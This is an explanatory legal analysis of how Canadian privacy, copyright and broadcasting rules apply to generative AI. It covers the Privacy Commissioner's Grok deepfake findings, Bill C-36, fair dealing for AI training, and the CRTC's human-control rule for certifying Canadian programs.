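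One can reasonably argue that a deepfake is not personal information. Unlike a leaked medical record, which discloses facts about a patient's health, a fabricated nude reveals nothing about the person's body. The harm resembles defamation, which has its own law. A broad definition of personal information might also cover rumours and caricatures handled by businesses, and require those businesses to get consent that the subjects would rarely give.

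One argument for treating deepfakes as personal information is that the Act's definition does not require the information to be true. The Act's accuracy rule would make little sense if the definition excluded false information. A credit file that wrongly records a bankruptcy is still about the person named in it, and that person needs the law's protection because the file is wrong. A deepfake can do similar damage. For example, an employer who recognises an applicant in a fake video may reject them because of what it seems to show.

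According to the Office's summary, the 2025 paper noted that outputs "may constitute personal information", in which case privacy law "would likely apply". In early 2026, the Office still thought the law could usefully be more explicit. It suggested that clarifying that privacy legislation applies to making or distributing altered content might provide certainty.

The Office was more definite in the Grok findings, concluding that a deepfake is the personal information of the individual it appears to be about, even if it is inaccurate. This conclusion depends on a real person being identifiable. The Forum's definition of deepfakes, quoted in the findings, also covers depictions of fictional people, but a picture of a person who does not exist would not normally be about an identifiable individual.

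This is probably the better reading of the Act, given how broad the definition is, but it is only the regulator's reading, and the Federal Court could disagree if a case reached it. The Office based its findings on consent and appropriate purpose. It did not apply the accuracy rule, which would fit a deepfake awkwardly because a fabricated nude, unlike a wrong date of birth, can be corrected only by deleting it.

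### Uses that PIPEDA does not cover

PIPEDA applies to personal information that an organisation handles in the course of commercial activities. It does not apply to an individual who uses information solely for personal or domestic purposes, or to an organisation that uses it solely for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes. A news programme that shows a deepfake to expose it will normally fall under the journalistic exemption, and a satirical film may fall under the artistic one.

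X Corp. and xAI argued that these exemptions applied because users made their images for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. The Office rejected the argument because the companies were acting commercially. PIPEDA can therefore apply to the company that generates an image even when the person who requested it is exempt.

That reasoning works less well for software that people run on their own computers. The Office relied on the fact that X Corp. and xAI hosted Grok and collected what users gave it. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download never receives the photograph a user supplies. The developer may have to answer for its training data, but it would be hard to say that it used the victim's likeness to make a particular image. If a former partner made the image out of spite, PIPEDA may not apply to anyone involved until a business publishes it.

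Criminal law could cover some of those cases. Bill C-16, which the Office was reviewing in early 2026, would make it a crime to distribute deepfakes without consent, but only if they show the person nude, exposing their sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. Many of the Grok images might not qualify. AI Forensics, another non-profit organisation, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated around the turn of the year and found that over half contained people in minimal attire, which can include a bikini.

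PIPEDA applies to a foreign company if it has a real and substantial connection to Canada, and the Office found that both X Corp. and xAI did. X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users in the country and xAI about 1.3 million.

### Enforcement and Bill C-36

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that X Corp. and xAI suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies disagreed with the findings and said a suspension was not warranted. As the Office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) explains, the generator could stay online because the Commissioner cannot issue orders under the current law. The companies did agree to quarterly reports and independent audits. The Office classed the complaint as well-founded and not resolved.

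The year before, Google had more openly refused the Office's recommendation to stop showing certain articles about a dropped criminal charge in searches for the person's name. Dufresne (2025) said in *Remarks by the Privacy Commissioner at the Annual Conference* that the Office was considering its options. The Federal Court can order an organisation to change its practices and award damages, but going to court takes time, and copies of a deepfake can spread in the meantime.

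The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026, four days after the Grok findings. It would replace the private-sector privacy rules in PIPEDA with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes it as the third attempt in six years, after two earlier bills died. The new law would still depend on consent, but the regulator could make orders and impose penalties, and individuals would have a broader right to sue.

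According to the law firm Osler, administrative penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for offences would be C$25 million or 5% of revenue, whichever is higher.

The bill would also give people a right to have their personal information deleted, which the minister, Evan Solomon, presented as a tool against deepfakes, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. This right would help only if a deepfake counts as the victim's personal information, so the Office's conclusion in the Grok case would matter under the new law too. Because the bill would keep PIPEDA's focus on commercial activities, according to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), a victim could presumably use the right to ask a platform to delete a video, but not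 against a private individual, such as a neighbour, who made it for amusement.

The planned Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would hold the new powers. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* points out that Cabinet would appoint the commissioner in charge of privacy, whereas the present Privacy Commissioner is an agent of Parliament whom both houses confirm. That could matter if the regulator had to act against a company the government was courting.

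In September, Rijo expected the fall session to decide the bill's fate (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026), but the bill was still not law in November. Michael Geist, a law professor, estimates that even if the bill passes, its rules will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Until then, a company that rejects the Office's recommendations about a deepfake risks a court case and bad publicity, but not a fine from the privacy regulator.

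## Copyright and Canadian broadcast content

Larchmont needed footage of the hockey player to make its fake testimonial, and the network that filmed his interviews probably owns the copyright in that footage. The network might sue Larchmont for copying it even if the player had agreed to the video. The player owns no copyright in his face or voice. Copyright and broadcasting rules mostly protect the people who make films, books and music, and the Copyright Board's and the CRTC's parts of the 2025 paper are mainly about them.

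According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the Board's part covers authorship, fair payment, and how governments in Canada and abroad are responding to generative AI. Digital Policy Alert lists copyright infringement as another subject.

According to the law firm Cassels, a federal consultation from October 2023 to January 2024 had already asked about three separate issues, which were the use of protected works to train AI, the authorship and ownership of AI output, and liability when output infringes. A court might find that a developer trained its model lawfully but is still liable for an output that reproduces somebody's illustration.

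### Training, authorship and liability

According to Peghin's *Copyright in the Age of AI* (2025), Canadian copyright law still assumes a human author, and Canada has less guidance on AI than the United States or the United Kingdom. *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004) is a useful starting point for all three questions. In that case, legal publishers sued over photocopying at a Toronto law library, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the library.

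Training a model normally involves copying the works it learns from. The Copyright Act permits fair dealing for certain purposes, including research, and in *CCH* the Court read "research" broadly enough to cover lawyers working for paying clients. A commercial developer could therefore argue that training is research. It would also have to show that the copying was fair, which depends partly on how much it copied and how the copying affects the market for the originals. Fairness is harder for a developer to show than it was for the library in *CCH*, because an image generator may compete with the illustrators whose work trained it, while lawyers who copied judgments were unlikely to publish competing law reports.

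*CCH* requires an author to exercise skill and judgment that are more than purely mechanical. Someone who asks an image generator for a lighthouse at dusk and keeps the first picture has probably shown little of either. An artist who generates several elements, redraws them and arranges them has a better claim to authorship, at least of their own contribution. A picture with no author probably has no copyright, so a studio that generated the backgrounds for its film might be unable to stop a competitor from reusing them.

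One submission to the federal consultation argued for protecting machine-assisted work when a person contributes enough creatively. It cited game companies that use generators to test concepts and write characters' dialogue, and it warned against rigid rules for identifying a human author. Some creators' groups oppose copyright in purely AI-generated content. The two positions are compatible, but how much human work protection should require is still undecided.

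Liability is also uncertain. If an output reproduces a substantial part of a protected work, the owner might sue the user who requested it, the company that runs the generator, or both. The Court held in *CCH* that the library did not authorize infringement merely by providing photocopiers that people could misuse. An AI company could rely on that, but a model, unlike a photocopier, may have memorized some of the works it trained on. The Privacy Commissioner refused to let X Corp. and xAI shift responsibility to Grok's users, but that was under PIPEDA, so a court would not have to follow the same reasoning in a copyright case.

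### What the Copyright Board can do

The Copyright Board's powers over tariffs, individual disputes and works with missing owners could all matter to AI training, though not equally.

If a collective representing illustrators wanted AI developers to pay for training on their work, it could propose a tariff, and the Copyright Board could set a fair rate. If the collective were negotiating with a single developer and they could not agree on a price, the Board could set it. The Board's power to license works whose owners cannot be found would help less. Applicants must first search for the owner, which is feasible for a film-maker adapting one forgotten novel but not for a developer training on a billion pictures.

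Tariffs also have a serious weakness. In *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a tariff approved by the Copyright Board does not bind a user who chooses not to take a licence. The copyright owner can still sue that user, but must prove infringement. A developer that believes training is fair dealing can therefore ignore the tariff and argue fair dealing if it is sued.

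Access Copyright and Copibec, two collectives that together serve about 45,000 writers, journalists, visual artists and publishers, have asked the government to amend the Copyright Act to make the Board's tariffs mandatory and enforceable. They also want any framework for generative AI to require transparency about training. Even a mandatory tariff would presumably cover only uses that need permission, and Parliament or the courts, not the Board, must decide whether training is one of them.

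### Permission or an exception

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large amounts of material. Much of the dispute about AI training is over whether Parliament should let developers copy protected works for this purpose without the owners' permission.

Opponents of an exception say that owners already sell this permission. In a submission published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), one participant pointed out that the journal publisher Elsevier and the US-based Copyright Clearance Center license text and data mining, and that newspapers license their articles for media monitoring. An exception would give customers free use of material that some of them now pay to use.

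That argument may persuade Parliament more than a court, because the Supreme Court held in *CCH* that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether a dealing is fair. The examples also come from organised publishers with large catalogues. They are good evidence that a developer can license scientific journals, but weaker evidence that it can license photographs taken by millions of amateurs.

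Creators also have trouble selling licences when they don't know who is using their work. paNOW reports that creative industry groups told MPs they wanted AI companies to reveal what they train on, which would help establish a licensing system. Erin Finlay, legal counsel for Access Copyright, said that without this information artists are "left completely in the cold". The groups said they were not asking the government to stop their AI competition.

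Copyright protects the expression in a work but not its facts, ideas or general style, and supporters of an exception can argue that a model mostly learns the unprotected parts. They can also argue that a large company can bear the cost of clearing rights more easily than a start-up can. Japan has a broad exception, so a developer refused permission in Canada might train its model in Japan and still sell the service to Canadians. Canadian creators would then receive nothing, and Canada would lose the investment.

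Cost is a good argument against making developers negotiate with every owner separately, but a weaker one against paying at all, because a collective licence could cover many owners in one transaction. The European Union has taken a middle course by allowing commercial text and data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. This spares developers many negotiations, but creators have to opt out and may not know that they need to.

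The government summarised what it heard in *Consultation on copyright in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025). Cultural organisations took part in large numbers, while technology companies responded less and Indigenous people provided limited input. The number of submissions against a copyright exception is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the case for one.

The House of Commons heritage committee took up the dispute in its 2026 report, *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Creative Industries*. The report groups the copyright issues under authorization, remuneration and transparency. On authorization, the committee favoured requiring prior permission for text and data mining, which is close to what creators had sought. The report discusses voluntary licensing under remuneration and the disclosure of training data under transparency. The committee also considered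 whether blockchain, a shared digital ledger, could help pay rights holders, and heard concerns about synthetic products flooding the market.

The report also discusses labelling and digital sovereignty. The committee's proposed label for fully AI-generated content would identify a song as AI-generated, but not the musicians whose songs were used to train the generator, so it would do little to get them paid. The report acknowledges benefits of AI, including greater efficiency, support for cultural diversity and improved safety.

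### How a program becomes Canadian

Captioning is an obvious example of the accessibility gains the CRTC describes in its part of the 2025 paper. Accessible Media Inc., which took part in a CRTC consultation on Canadian content, supported using AI to streamline production and improve accessibility, but not to replace the people who provide captions and sign language.

The CRTC insists on openness about AI, and the Canadian content rules give it a practical reason to do so. It rewards productions for hiring Canadian writers, so it needs to know whether a person wrote the script.

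On 18 November 2025, two months after the paper came out, the CRTC (2025) issued Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2025-299, which redefines a "Canadian program" for both traditional broadcasters and streaming services. The CRTC had received 480 written submissions and held a public hearing with 78 parties.

A Canadian company must produce the program, and Canadians must retain at least 20% of the copyright. At least 75% of service costs must be paid to Canadians, and at least 75% of post-production costs must be for work done in Canada by Canadians or Canadian companies. The program also earns points for Canadians in key creative positions. The director, the screenwriter and the showrunner (the creative leader of a series) are worth two points each, and most other positions are worth one.

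The CRTC divides the points a production earns by the points possible for the positions it uses. If Canadians own more than half of the copyright, the program needs at least 60%, and a live-action program also needs a Canadian director or screenwriter and a Canadian in at least one of the two lead roles. If Canadians own between 20% and 50%, the program needs at least 80%, and both the director and the screenwriter must be Canadian.

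A hypothetical drama called *Night Ferry* meets the spending rules and belongs entirely to its Canadian producer. Its composer generates rough melodies with AI, chooses among them and writes the finished score.

| Position | Who fills it | Points earned | Points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Canadian | 2 | 2 |
| Screenwriter | American | 0 | 2 |
| First lead performer | Canadian | 1 | 1 |
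| Second lead performer | British | 0 | 1 |
| Director of photography | Canadian | 1 | 1 |
| Picture editor | Canadian | 1 | 1 |
| Music composer | Canadian, using AI tools | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **9** |

*Night Ferry* scores 66.7% and qualifies. If the producer replaces the composer with a music generator for the whole score, the film drops to five points out of nine, or 55.6%, and no longer qualifies, because a role filled by AI earns no points, as McCarthy Tétrault's *CRTC Signals Human-First Approach to AI in Canadian Content Certification* (2026) explains.

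But the CRTC leaves unused positions out of the calculation. If it treated *Night Ferry* as a film without a composer, the score would be five out of eight, or 62.5%, and the film would pass. The policy does not specify which calculation applies. The first is probably right, because under the second a producer whose film failed with a foreign composer could make it pass by replacing the composer with software.

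The producer could also recover the lost point with the bonus point the CRTC gives to a story set entirely in Canada with Canadian lead characters. Bonus points do not increase the number of points possible, so *Night Ferry* would be back at six out of nine, even with a fully generated musical score.

### Whether anyone can test human control

Participants in the consultation disagreed about AI. Unions and creators' groups, including the Directors Guild of Canada, wanted it to remain a support tool. The Independent Broadcast Group argued that AI-generated elements should not affect a production's status as long as the people using the tool were Canadian. Pelmorex, which runs weather channels, wanted its AI-assisted avatar to count as Canadian content when its Canadian staff produced it. Another broadcaster, Channel Zero, urged the CRTC to encourage experiments rather than make hard rules.

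The CRTC decided that humans should fill the key creative positions and hold creative control, with AI available to assist them. It reasoned that human control supports work and pay for Canadian creators. It also conceded that the consultation had produced no clear policy proposals on AI, which helps to explain why the rule is so short.

The policy defines a Canadian as a citizen or permanent resident, so barring AI systems from earning points changes little. The requirement of creative control adds more, because without it a producer could credit a Canadian as screenwriter for typing one prompt and approving the resulting script.

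McCarthy Tétrault raises a serious objection when it asks how the CRTC will assess that control and how much AI a person can use before losing it. The CRTC may demand contracts, affidavits and other documents, and it checks on-screen credits to see who worked on a script. These records show whom the producer hired more clearly than who chose the words. Drafts and prompt histories would be better evidence, but the policy does not specifically require producers to keep them. The CRTC also has no numerical limit on AI use, and a limit might not help much, since a writer can generate a hundred pages with AI, discard ninety-nine and still be in control.

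The firm also objects that the CRTC has traditionally tried to treat technologies alike but now singles out AI. The CRTC did not single out computer animation when animators moved from hand drawing to computers, although that change also affected jobs. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a computer animator is still a person whom the points system can count. The same policy treats a virtual camera operator, who directs a digital camera inside a computer-generated scene, the same as a conventional one. The CRTC therefore readily accepts new tools when a person operates them. Its distinction is consistent with a system meant to support Canadian creators, though it leaves the problem of deciding when the person is really in charge.

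The rule also has gaps. News and public affairs programs made solely by Canadian broadcasters qualify automatically, without the points test, so a broadcaster would not lose points for using a synthetic newsreader. The policy also does not require producers to tell viewers when they have used AI, even though participants were concerned that audiences might not recognise it.

The CRTC (2026) proposed regulations in February to give the new definition legal force from 1 September, or from the date of registration if that came later. The draft incorporates the policy's criteria, including the passage on AI. Any program certified as a Canadian film or video for the federal tax credit would also qualify. Such a program would not have to pass the CRTC's own test, so it would have to meet a human-control rule only if the tax-credit office applied a similar one.

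Canadian status affects what broadcasters and streaming services can count towards their obligations. The CRTC (2026) issued a companion decision on Canadian programming expenditures in May. According to *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes* (Karadeglija, 2026), it said in August that it would also go ahead with rules on making Canadian content available and visible on streaming services. Those efforts had already played a part in ending trade talks with the United States. If the visibility rules use the new definition, a streaming service could have to promote the version of *Night Ferry* with a human composer but not the one with a generated score.
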